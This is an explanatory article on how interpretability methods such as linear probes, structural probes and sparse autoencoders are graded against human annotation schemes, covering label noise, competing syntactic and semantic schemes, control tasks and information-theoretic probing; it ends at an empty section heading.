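# Human-defined categories as ground truth for evaluating interpretability methods

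## What is being graded, and against what?

Interpretability research studies which properties of an input a neural network detects, where it represents them and how it uses them. Anyone who proposes a method for this has to show that it works, which is difficult because nobody has a list of the properties a given network actually detects. So researchers usually grade the method against categories that people already have, such as parts of speech, topics or sentiments.

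A researcher wants to know whether a language model distinguishes nouns from other words. She collects sentences in which linguists have marked the part of speech of every word, runs them through the model, and records the numbers the model computes for each word at one layer. She then trains a small classifier to guess "noun" or "not a noun" from those numbers alone, and tests it on words she held back. The classifier agrees with the linguists almost every time, and she reports that the model represents nouns.

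In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier of this sort on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Choosing among twelve coarse tags (noun, verb, determiner and so on), the classifier matched the linguists' tag 92.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% for always naming the most common tag. The 92.3% measures agreement between the classifier and some linguists, so concluding that BERT represents nouns takes further assumptions.

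### Representations, probes, sparse autoencoders and latent knowledge

A network processes its input in layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called a *representation*, for the input or for each word of it. In the version of BERT that Elazar and colleagues studied, each vector has 768 entries. In this thin sense of "representation", which is common in machine learning, any internal state counts. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, contrasts it with the explanatory sense used by philosophers of cognitive science, in which saying that a system represents a property implies that it would have failed at its task if it hadn't represented that property. The researcher with the nouns has measured something about representations in the thin sense, but her conclusion sounds like a claim in the philosophers' sense.

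A *concept* is a way of sorting inputs, whether a person's or a model's. When people have named a concept and can label examples with it, it is a *human category*, and the label that an annotator gave an example, treated as correct for scoring, is the *gold label*. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict a human category from a representation $h$. The model itself stays frozen. A linear probe computes

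$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where training sets the weights $W$ and $b$, and the softmax function turns the results into one probability per tag. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that the resulting score depends on the probe, on the labelled examples, on the model and on the data that trained the model. It is easy to report it as though it depended on the model alone.

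A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns without labels. It is a second network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Its encoder turns $h$ into a longer vector $z$, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$ from $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a *latent*, which is active on some inputs and silent on the rest, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent contributes when it is active. There are usually several times as many latents as entries in $h$: with 768 entries and an expansion factor of eight, 6,144 of them. Training minimises, on average over a large body of text,

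$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises the sum of the activations' sizes, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

Counting the active latents would be a more natural penalty, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that such a count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it gives gradient descent no signal for reducing it. The substitute penalizes the size of the activations. An SAE could lower this penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder column, without activating fewer latents, so designers usually fix the columns at length one. Even then, the penalty shrinks activations that ought to be large. The popular TopK variant avoids this by dropping the penalty, keeping the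 $k$ largest entries of $z$ and setting the others to zero.

This loss has no term for nouns or any other category, so someone has to work out afterwards what each latent responds to, generally from the texts that activate it most. Much of the literature calls latents "features", but it is safer to keep *feature* for a direction that the model itself uses, because a given latent may not match one.

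*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, even where people cannot check the answer. Suppose a model has read a large program, and its internal state depends on whether the program contains a flaw that no human reviewer can find. A *reporter* is a component that learns to answer a question, such as "is there a flaw?", from such an internal state. People can grade a reporter on questions they can settle themselves, but they want to use it on questions they can't, so the lack of an answer key is more serious here than it is for nouns.

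### How the scores work

Accuracy, the share of examples that a method gets right, misleads when a category is rare. Most evaluations of single categories therefore count three things. A true positive is an example that the method flags and that carries the gold label; a false positive is one that it flags wrongly; a false negative is one that it misses. Writing TP, FP and FN for the three counts:

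$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

Precision is the share of flagged examples that belong to the category. Recall is the share of the category that the method flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

Suppose a text has 1,000 words, 200 of them nouns, and one latent is active on 100 words, of which 90 are nouns. Its precision is 0.90, its recall 0.45 and its F1 0.60. Its accuracy of 88% is misleadingly high, since a latent that was never active would reach 80%. The low recall and the F1 score would be the same whether the latent is a poor detector of nouns or an excellent detector of something narrower, such as names of physical objects, which the linguists had no reason to mark.

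### Where the right answers come from

*Ground truth* is whatever an evaluation treats as the right answer. In this field it comes mostly from three kinds of source. The first is expert annotation. Elazar and colleagues, for example, took their part-of-speech tags from the English UD Treebank and their phrase boundaries from OntoNotes, two collections of text with grammatical labels. The second is a dataset whose examples are labelled by attribute or topic, such as whether a review is favourable, whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, or which section of a newspaper an article came from. The third is a list of concepts that the researcher expects the model to need for a task, drawn up before examining the model's internals.

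The list of expected concepts has the weakest support, because it rests only on the researcher's theory of the task. Concept bottleneck models provide some evidence of how such lists go wrong. In these models, the designer forces a network to pass its decision through a fixed set of human concepts, and Barez and colleagues note that accuracy drops when the set omits something relevant. A list that looks sensible to its author can therefore omit something the task requires. Whether an unconstrained network would have used the concepts on the list is a separate question.

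Researchers use human categories as a standard because the ideal one, the network's own features, is unknown. Training rewards a network for its outputs and does not require the steps in between to match anything people have a word for. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a problem of faithfulness. An explanation should accurately reflect the model's internal reasoning, but typically nobody knows that reasoning in advance, so there is nothing to compare the explanation with. Human categories are available, other people can check the labels, and researchers can compare methods on the same examples. The results also come in words that readers understand, which is a large part of what people want from interpretability.

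Belinkov points out that the substitution confines research to properties for which annotated datasets exist, often only in English, and to properties that someone already thought relevant, which can bias the conclusions. It also makes a probe's failure hard to interpret. If a probe for nouns did badly, the model might not distinguish nouns from other words, the probe might be too weak to extract the distinction, the labels might be inconsistent, or the model might sort words in some other way that works just as well.

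### Four claims that one score can be taken to support

A good score is no easier to read. When the researcher says that the model represents nouns, she could mean any of the following.

- *Presence*: the representation contains information from which the category can be recovered.
- *Organisation*: the model arranges its representations by this category, so that noun versus non-noun is one of the divisions the model itself makes.
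- *Use*: later layers of the model rely on the category in producing the output.
- *Unit*: the direction or latent that the method found is one of the model's own features, and not a blend of several, a piece of one, or something that merely goes along with it.

Her score bears most directly on presence, but even there it needs a check, because a probe may simply learn which words are nouns. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that maps the vector for "walk" to "verb" regardless of the word's role in the sentence. The control tasks in Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) measure how much of a probe's score could come from such learning. Presence is also a rather weak claim, because the raw sentence contains the information too, or the linguists could not have labelled it. A probe's success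 is interesting because the probe is simple, so presence is best understood as a claim about how easily one can extract the category.

A linear probe's success in identifying nouns does not show that the model organises words mainly by part of speech. The probe needs only a boundary with most nouns on one side, and it can find one even if the model's main divisions are elsewhere. Elazar and colleagues tested six grammatical and semantic labellings on the same layer of BERT, including grammatical relations, named entities and the beginnings of phrases. On all six, their probes did better than always guessing the most common label. The representation can't be organised chiefly by all six at once, so a high score for one labelling gives little reason to think that it is the main scheme by which BERT sorts words.

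To test whether BERT uses a given kind of information, Elazar and colleagues removed it from the model's representation. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered representation. BERT normally predicted a hidden word correctly 57.0% of the time. This fell to 33.3% after they removed all the coarse part-of-speech information, but only to 54.6% after they deleted the same number of random directions, so BERT does seem to rely on part of speech.

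When Elazar and colleagues removed only the distinction between nouns and everything else, BERT's word prediction accuracy fell from 56.98% to 55.79%, compared with between 56.05% and 56.49% after random deletions. This suggests that the noun category, the one in the researcher's report, makes almost no difference to BERT's predictions. Removing the distinction between determiners (words like "the") and everything else lowered accuracy by about six points. With all words visible, a probe identified the beginnings of phrases 85.1% of the time, but removing that information very slightly improved word prediction. BERT may still use nouns and phrase beginnings as categories, because the procedure deletes only what a linear probe can find. Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged performance may mean that the model has a second copy of the information or another route to the prediction. Elazar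 and colleagues suspect that BERT deals with phrase boundaries at an earlier layer.

On Harding's account, a component represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the model can get the property wrong. The first two conditions are close to the presence and use claims. As an example of the third, if BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, a natural explanation is that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb, which makes sense only if BERT can misrepresent a part of speech. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third condition, arguing that misrepresentation alone explains nothing. The dispute matters less for grading methods than it might seem, because an error of the predicted kind is good evidence of use whether or not the definition includes that condition. Under either definition,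 the researcher chooses the property beforehand, so a component could meet all of Harding's criteria for "noun" even if the model's own category were slightly different, such as "word that can follow *the*".

The unit claim has to exclude that possibility, and it is the hardest of the four claims to support with labels. Elazar and colleagues had to delete 264 of BERT's 768 dimensions before linear probes could no longer predict the twelve coarse part-of-speech tags for visible words. Some of those directions may have carried only information that correlates with the tags, so the count probably overstates how widely BERT spreads the tag information. Still, BERT doesn't seem to have a single direction for each part of speech, and the researchers say it is unclear whether such models have separate, abstract representations of these properties at all. Causal evidence doesn't settle the question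 either. Barez and colleagues observe that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of several structures involved in refusal.

Probing studies often need to show only that a model contains information about a category. Work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually aims to find the features the model itself uses, which is why SAEs are trained without labels. Yet a common way to grade an SAE is to measure how well its latents match categories that people had already labelled.

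## Where do the human categories come from, and how firm are they?

Most grammatical labels come from an annotation scheme, which is a list of categories with a manual for applying them. Whoever writes the manual has to settle questions on which linguists disagree, so a scheme embodies a theory of language even if its users treat the labels as facts. In *Schrödinger's Tree*, Kulmizev and Nivre (2021) warn against confusing theory with fact. Anyone can observe the order of words in a sentence, but linguists have to infer its grammatical structure from indirect evidence, such as which words can replace one another. A lot of research depends on these inferences; the systematic review *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) covers 147 studies that used probes to look for grammatical knowledge in language models.

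### Two trees for one sentence

In a dependency tree, every word except the root attaches to another word, called its *head*. Universal Dependencies (UD), a scheme that linguists have applied to many languages, treats content words such as nouns and main verbs as heads and attaches function words to them. In "The dog has chased the cat from the room", "has" therefore attaches to "chased", and "from" attaches to "room". Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) also treats auxiliary verbs and prepositions as heads, so "chased" attaches to "has", and "room" attaches to "from".

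| Word | Head under UD | Head under SUD |
|---|---|---|
| has | chased | none (root) |
| chased | none (root) | has |
| from | room | chased |
| room | chased | from |

All four words have different heads in UD and SUD, and neither analysis is a mistake. UD's designers wanted sentences with the same meaning to have similar trees in different languages. In Kulmizev and Nivre's example, the Finnish word *huoneesta* means "from the room", so there is no preposition to attach. UD links the verb directly to the word for "room" in both English and Finnish. SUD's designers wanted trees that show such differences between languages.

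Both choices have critics. *The Grammar Does the Work* (2026) recounts an objection by the linguists Osborne and Gerdes, who found that in nearly all languages, links between words are longer in UD than in more purely syntactic trees. UD's claim to be universal is also questionable. According to *The UD-NewsCrawl Treebank* (2025), which describes a large Tagalog annotation project, UD defines the subject relation using roles typical of Indo-European languages, and English remains the default point of reference.

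### Which scheme fits a model better?

If a model's representations clearly matched one scheme better than the other, that would be a reason to prefer that scheme as a standard. In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) looked for such a difference in a multilingual version of BERT and in ELMo, an older type of model. Both models are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiment is still the clearest illustration of the problem.

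They used Hewitt and Manning's *structural probe*, which predicts a whole tree instead of one label per word. It learns a matrix $B$ such that

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert_2^2 \approx \text{the number of links between words } i \text{ and } j .$$

The target distance between "chased" and "room" is 1 under UD and 2 under SUD. A second matrix does the same for each word's depth below the root. An algorithm then builds the tree with the smallest total distance in which every link runs from a shallower word to a deeper one. The score is the percentage of words assigned the correct head.

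Kulmizev and colleagues trained separate probes on UD and SUD versions of the same sentences in 13 languages. For BERT, the UD probes scored 3 points higher on average at layer 7, the layer with the widest gap, and 4 points higher when the probes could use a weighted average of all layers. The UD lead exceeded 10 points in Italian and Japanese. The SUD probe scored higher in Basque, and Finnish and Korean showed no clear difference. Kulmizev and colleagues also list Turkish among the exceptions, but the scores they quote for it, 52 for UD and 43 for SUD, contradict this.

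SUD trees are taller, because prepositions and auxiliaries add extra steps between content words. The longest path from the root averaged 5.9 links under SUD and 4.2 under UD. Across languages, the increase in height correlated at 0.82 with UD's lead. Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that tree height largely explains the lead. But we would expect this correlation both if linear probes had trouble with tall trees and if BERT really did relate content words directly to each other. Either way, the scores can't differ much in a language with few function words, because the two schemes produce nearly the same trees.

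To check whether SUD is simply harder to learn, Kulmizev and colleagues trained full parsers, which adjust BERT itself instead of leaving it frozen. The parsers attached 89.9% of words correctly under UD and 89.6% under SUD, a difference that was not statistically significant. This shows that SUD's trees can be learned from text, but a linear probe might still have trouble with them because it is far less flexible than a full parser. However, *A Systematic Comparison of Syntactic Representations of Dependency Parsing* (2025) found that parsers mostly scored better on UD than on transformed versions of its trees, and that standard measures of learnability and complexity did not fully explain why.

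Jian and Reddy (2022), in *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax*, reached the opposite result with a method that involves no training on trees. When BERT computes a word's representation, it draws on the other words in proportions called attention weights. Jian and Reddy averaged these weights at one layer and linked the words of each sentence into the tree with the highest total weight. Attention also reflects non-grammatical relationships, such as similarity of meaning. To filter these out, they used BERT's predictions to find substitutes for each word (such as "figured" or "knew" for "thought") and averaged the attention weights over the altered sentences. This averaging should preserve the grammatical links and tend to weaken the others.

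Jian and Reddy scored the same trees for 1,000 English sentences against both SUD and UD, and found that they contained 59.0% of SUD's links but only 46.4% of UD's. Trees built without any substitutions contained 56.0% and 44.3%, so the attention weights already resembled SUD more closely. Switching from UD to SUD raised the final score by 12.6 points, whereas the method raised it by 2.1 points on UD and 3.0 on SUD. The method's trees contained only 2.3% of UD's "oblique" links, the type that joins "chased" to "room".

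Jian and Reddy suggest that the two studies disagree because a trained probe and an untrained method may recover different kinds of linguistic information. This is plausible, because the probe uses the model's representations, while the untrained method uses the weights that govern how information moves between words. The studies also measure different things. A probe learns each scheme separately, so its score shows how easily that scheme's trees can be extracted. Jian and Reddy instead build one set of trees without reference to either scheme and score how closely it resembles each. UD trees could therefore be easy to extract from a model that moves information along paths more like SUD's.

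Some of the disagreement may have more ordinary causes. Kulmizev and colleagues' score depends on which word is the head, while Jian and Reddy ignored the direction of links, so for them "has" and "chased" form the same link under both schemes. SUD's links are also slightly shorter (2.94 words on average in the English treebank, against 3.13), which would favour any method that tends to connect neighbouring words. The models also differed, since Jian and Reddy used versions of BERT trained only on English. So it would be rash to conclude from either study that BERT's own grammar is UD or SUD.

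### Distinctions that UD leaves out

Newer and much larger models raise a further difficulty, which is that their representations may contain grammatical distinctions missing from the scheme altogether. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, tested 13 models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. They trained structural probes on UD trees and then applied them to sets of questions such as:

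- "What did she see him eat?"
- "What did she expect him to eat?"
- "What did she think he ate?"

Under UD, the person eating ("him" or "he") is one link away from the verb in all three questions, so a probe that recovered only UD distances would give roughly the same distance each time. But in most layers of all 13 models, the distance was longer in the "expect" question than in the "see" question, and shorter in the "think" question. The differences were modest, roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on a baseline of 2 to 3. The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance but not the shorter one, since the two words are adjacent in both "him eat" and "he ate".

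Chen and Chin's preferred explanation comes from Chomsky's Minimalist Program, in which the grammar builds a sentence in units called phases. They propose that words inside the same completed phase end up closer together in the model's representations. To test this, they replaced the model's internal representation of the main verb with that of a verb from another type of question, leaving the text unchanged. In 8 of the 13 models, all the distances they tracked changed in the predicted directions. They have no principled account of why the other models did not fit the pattern, and they present phases as one possible explanation. The observation is better supported than the theory, and it is enough to call into question the use of UD as ground truth. UD has no label for the difference the probe detected between the questions, and an evaluation against UD distances would count that difference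 as error.

A good match with UD may also be a poor guide to how well a model handles grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) found in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* that, across 32 models, the syntactic features extracted by probes did not predict performance on targeted tests of English grammar.

### Competing schemes for who did what to whom

The same problem arises with labels for meaning. In "Mary bought a book", Mary's *semantic role* is that of the person doing the buying. The PropBank scheme labels her "Arg0", one of a handful of numbered roles. VerbNet labels her "Agent", one of about thirty roles that apply across verbs. FrameNet labels her "Buyer", a role specific to situations of buying. In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) investigated whether the choice of scheme changes what a probe appears to reveal about multilingual BERT.

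Kuznetsov and Gurevych's design isolates the effect of the labels unusually well. For each language, English and German, they used one set of sentences annotated under all three schemes, and they kept the model and the type of probe the same. The English data had 5 role labels under PropBank, 23 under VerbNet and 189 under FrameNet. The probe received the verb and the other word, each as a weighted mixture of BERT's layers, and learned the weights. They inspected these weights to see which layers the probe relied on.

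In English, the probes' accuracy hardly depended on the scheme (96% for PropBank, 94% for VerbNet and 92% for FrameNet), but the layers they used did. For the word filling the role, the probes mostly used the layers that are also useful for recovering dependency relations. For the verb, the PropBank probe used these layers too, while the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied on layers associated with the identity of the word. This makes sense because VerbNet and FrameNet assign roles according to groups of verbs with related meanings. A researcher studying where BERT represents the verb's contribution to semantic roles would therefore get a different answer depending on which labels she used.

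In the German results, however, the PropBank probe behaved like the VerbNet and FrameNet probes. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute this to how the dataset was made. Its PropBank labels were converted semi-automatically from FrameNet annotations, and the numbered roles were consistent within each FrameNet situation instead of being independent of the verb. Two datasets can therefore both be called PropBank and use different categories. The German set was small, with about 5,500 labelled roles, and the learned weights show where a probe finds information, which may not be where the model uses it. Still, the labels explain the change in the PropBank result more neatly than anything about BERT does.

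### Errors within one scheme

Even with an agreed scheme, annotators make mistakes and apply the rules inconsistently. The Wall Street Journal articles in the Penn Treebank are a standard source of English part-of-speech tags, which an automatic tagger produced and people then corrected. By 2011 the best taggers matched the corrected tags on about 97.3% of words, and on every word in 56% of sentences. An analysis of the remaining errors suggested that improving the categories and labels would help more than improving the learning methods.

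The blog post *Why you should not use the Penn Treebank to train a parser* (2006) reports a check of whether phrases that occur more than once in the treebank always have the same analysis. Of 36,306 such phrases, 5,646 (about 15%) had more than one analysis. In 3,088 of these, the part-of-speech tags differed. For example, "clerical" in "clerical workers" is tagged as an adjective in one place and a noun in another. The post offers 15% as a reasonable guess at the treebank's minimum inconsistency, but this seems too high as an estimate of how many labels are wrong. A phrase that occurs a hundred times counts as inconsistent if a single occurrence differs, and some phrases deserve different analyses in different contexts. However, the search can't detect a mistake that annotators made every time.

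Label errors limit the score that a perfect method could achieve. Suppose that a category has two values, that a share $\varepsilon$ of the gold labels is wrong, and that a method gives the truly correct answer on a share $a$ of examples. If the method's mistakes are independent of the annotators', its expected score is

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon .$$

A perfect method has $a = 1$ and scores $1-\varepsilon$, which is 97% if 3% of the labels are wrong. Random errors slightly shrink the differences between methods but do not change their order. Systematic errors are worse. If annotators habitually mistag a certain word, a probe can learn the mistake from its training examples and score points for repeating it in the test. It could then beat a method that is always right, so a score above $1-\varepsilon$ is evidence that a method has learned the annotators' mistakes.

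For rare categories, even a few label errors can put a low ceiling on the score a detector can get. Suppose 50 of 1,000 examples truly belong to the category, and the annotators miss 10 of these and wrongly include 10 others. Then 98% of their labels are correct. A perfect detector flags the 50 true members, but only 40 of them carry the gold label, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. Anyone who saw only the score would probably blame the detector for the annotators' errors.

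Annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong. Kulmizev and Nivre give the classic example "she saw the man with the telescope", where either she or the man may have the telescope. If 70 of 100 annotators choose the first reading and 30 the second, the usual practice is to take the majority's answer as the gold label. A model that represents both readings then looks partly wrong. Researchers call such disagreement *human label variation*, and some keep the whole distribution of answers, so that the ideal prediction is 70% for one reading and 30% for the other. More careful annotation would not remove the variation, because the sentence has two readings. Some words are similarly hard to place in any one part of speech. An annotation manual can impose a convention for them, which makes the labels more consistent but does not make the category any more real.

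Cleaning up labels can also change what they measure. The CUB dataset, on which researchers have tested concept bottleneck models and later sparse autoencoders, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowd workers labelled each photograph for 312 visible attributes, such as wing colour, but their answers are noisy. Researchers working on concept bottlenecks often take a majority vote within each species, so if most photographs of crows are labelled "black wings", all of them get that label. This makes the labels consistent, but they now describe the species rather than the individual photograph. A method can then score perfectly on crows' wing colour just by recognising crows, and it is marked wrong if it correctly detects no wings in a photograph where they are out of view.

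## If a probe can predict a human label, does the model have that category?

A probe for parts of speech can get most answers right just by memorising words, because most English words nearly always have the same tag. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how well a probe can do by memorising. Their experiments used ELMo, but researchers still use versions of the method on current models.

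### Random tags

To build a *control task*, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each distinct word in the Penn Treebank one of the corpus's 45 part-of-speech tags, drawing each tag about as often as it occurs in the real data. Each word kept its tag in every sentence, so if "run" was assigned the adjective tag, it was labelled an adjective in both "they run" and "a long run". Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag, and it can't learn the tag of a word that never occurred in its training data. The best possible score is therefore the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus some lucky guesses on the rest.

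The researcher trains one probe on the real tags and another of the same type on the random ones. The difference between their scores is the *selectivity*:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with probes that have a hidden layer, which can also pick up non-linear patterns. On ELMo's first layer, they got these percentages:

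| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones. It mostly helped the probe memorise, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units removed more than half of the extra capacity for memorising, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was then the most popular way to constrain probes, but it slightly reduced selectivity, to 4.1.

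The control measures how well a linear probe can memorise when it has no other information. A probe trained on real tags does have other information, and subtracting the scores does not show how much of it the probe used. The control score of 71.2 therefore does not mean that 71.2 of the probe's 97.2 points on real tags came from memory.

Selectivity is also hard to compare between tasks. For dependency trees, Hewitt and Liang's control randomly assigned each word one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The simplest probe they tried, linear in each of the two words it compares, found 89.0% of the real heads and 82.4% of the control heads, a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer found 92.3% and 93.0%, a selectivity of −0.7, and with two hidden layers selectivity was 1.9. The control may be the easier task, because a word's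 assigned rule depends only on the word, while its real head depends on the rest of the sentence. A negative selectivity therefore does not mean that ELMo has no information about syntax.

The same thing happens in newer models. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked selectivity as Pythia models trained, and found that it was negative at every checkpoint for the length of dependency links and for a word's depth in the tree. It still rose steadily, so the trend was informative even though the sign was not. The opposite happened when probes had to predict statistics of short word sequences. The training and test data had no sequences in common, so the control probe could not rely on memorized ones. It did worse than always guessing the average, and subtracting its negative score made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score.

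### Which layer is better?

Several earlier studies had found that probes tagged parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reproduced the difference, with 97.2% accuracy on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify words more easily from the first layer because it is closer to the input.

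They also tested an untrained network running on ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe on it reached 96.3% accuracy, almost as high as on the second layer. Selectivity was only 20.6 on the untrained network, though, so probes on it had far more opportunity to rely on word identity. The similar accuracies therefore don't show that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

For dependency heads, the reversal depends on the probe. The simplest probe was slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7 against 6.2), while the one with a hidden layer was more selective on the second (1.4 against −1.0). Hewitt and Liang describe the second layer's advantage as consistent across all probes, but the simplest probe is an exception in their own figures. Even for parts of speech, the second layer is more selective only because its control score is lower. These results are a good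 reason to distrust the old ranking, but they support the new one only weakly.

### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Accuracy ignores how hard a probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that includes the effort. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the representations $h_1, \dots, h_n$, but only Alice has the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives each label a probability, she needs

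$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i)$$

bits. A label that the probe considers nearly certain costs almost nothing, one with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 costs three.

Bob does not have the trained probe, however, so the message has to pay for that too. In what Voita and Titov call the *online code*, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without using a probe. Both of them then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. With $K$ possible labels, $n_1$ labels in the first block, later blocks $B_2, \dots, B_S$, and $p_{<k}$ for the probe trained on everything before block $k$, the total length is

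$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{k=2}^{S} \sum_{j \in B_k} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{<k}(y_j \mid h_j)} .$$

The message is short if a probe can learn the pattern from a few examples. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubled the total sent.

Their other method charges for the probe's weights directly. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution, and computes

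$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\,[L(\theta)] + \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\Vert\, \alpha),$$

where $L(\theta)$ is the number of bits the labels cost with a probe whose weights are $\theta$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such weights, $\alpha$ is the distribution Alice and Bob agreed on in advance, $\beta$ is the one that training produces, and the KL divergence measures how far apart they are. A probe that needs many precisely set weights is expensive to send. The two methods gave similar results.

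Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's initial word vectors, which don't depend on context, it scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so selectivity was negative. But the online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. The code for the random tags was longer because the probe could reproduce them only by learning a long list of exceptions. In eight of the ten probe designs they tried on these vectors, accuracy was no higher on the real tags than on the random ones, while the code for the real tags was always shorter. Code length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. In a second set of experiments, probes tagged words with 97.8% accuracy from ELMo's trained first layer and 95.7% from a randomised one, while the online codes were 192 and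 294 kilobits.

Code length and selectivity rank ELMo's layers differently, though. The real tags took 96 kilobits to encode from the first layer and 115 from the second, which favours the first. The random tags took 515 and 717. Subtracting the real code length from the random one, by analogy with selectivity, puts the second layer ahead again. So the ranking depends on whether having easily identifiable words should count against a layer. More careful measurement will not settle that, because it is a decision about what "representing parts of speech" should mean.

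### Is there anything to find in a representation?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made a more basic objection. People often describe probing as a way to find out how much information a representation contains about some property. The standard measure of this is mutual information. If $T$ is the tag and $R$ the representation, it is

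$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag before anyone looks at the representation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

A network computes its representations from the sentence $S$, and processing can only preserve information or lose it, so $I(T;R)$ can't exceed $I(T;S)$. Now assume that no two words in context ever get exactly the same vector. This is plausible, because there are only countably many sentences and the space of possible vectors is continuous. One could then, in principle, reconstruct the sentence from its representations, so nothing has been lost and

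$$I(T;R) = I(T;S).$$

On this definition, BERT's representations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text does. The argument does not depend on BERT having learned anything, so it applies equally to an untrained network or an encrypted copy of the sentence. We could therefore learn only about the language from a perfect probe. Pimentel and colleagues also reject the distinction between a representation that encodes grammar and a probe that has learned the task. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, a more accurate probe always gives a better estimate, so there is no reason to keep the probe simple.

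Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control always gives it the same tag, so a look-up table is the ideal solution and the ambiguity that makes real tagging interesting is lost. They add that selecting probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, although learning a language involves a great deal of memorising. Hewitt and Liang had noticed that their larger probe often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plurals, and took this as a sign that less selective probes can be less faithful to the model. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe made fewer mistakes overall. This is true but doesn't quite answer the complaint, which was about how the probe reached its answers.

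One study measured what context adds by comparing multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. The researchers used the strongest probes they could train, in 11 languages. For parts of speech, BERT provided more information than fastText in only five languages, and the largest gain, in Korean, was 8.8% of the total uncertainty about the label. For the labels of dependency links, BERT provided more information in every language, but the gain was never more than about 12%. The researchers conclude that part-of-speech tagging is not a very informative test, because the word alone provides most of the information needed to predict the tag.

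In Turkish, the estimated gain from BERT over fastText for parts of speech was −4.2%. A negative gain is impossible in theory, since BERT's vector identifies the word and so must contain at least the information in fastText's. The probe had failed to extract that information from about 38,000 training words. Real probes, and the later layers of a real model, can likewise fail to extract information that is present. Probing can therefore measure only how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a reasonable aim but say they have no rigorous definition of ease of extraction. Voita and Titov's code length is one candidate. *Pareto Probing* (2020) suggests reporting the best accuracy attainable at each level of probe complexity, because researchers can game either accuracy or simplicity if they look at only one.

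### Are the two kinds of control equivalent?

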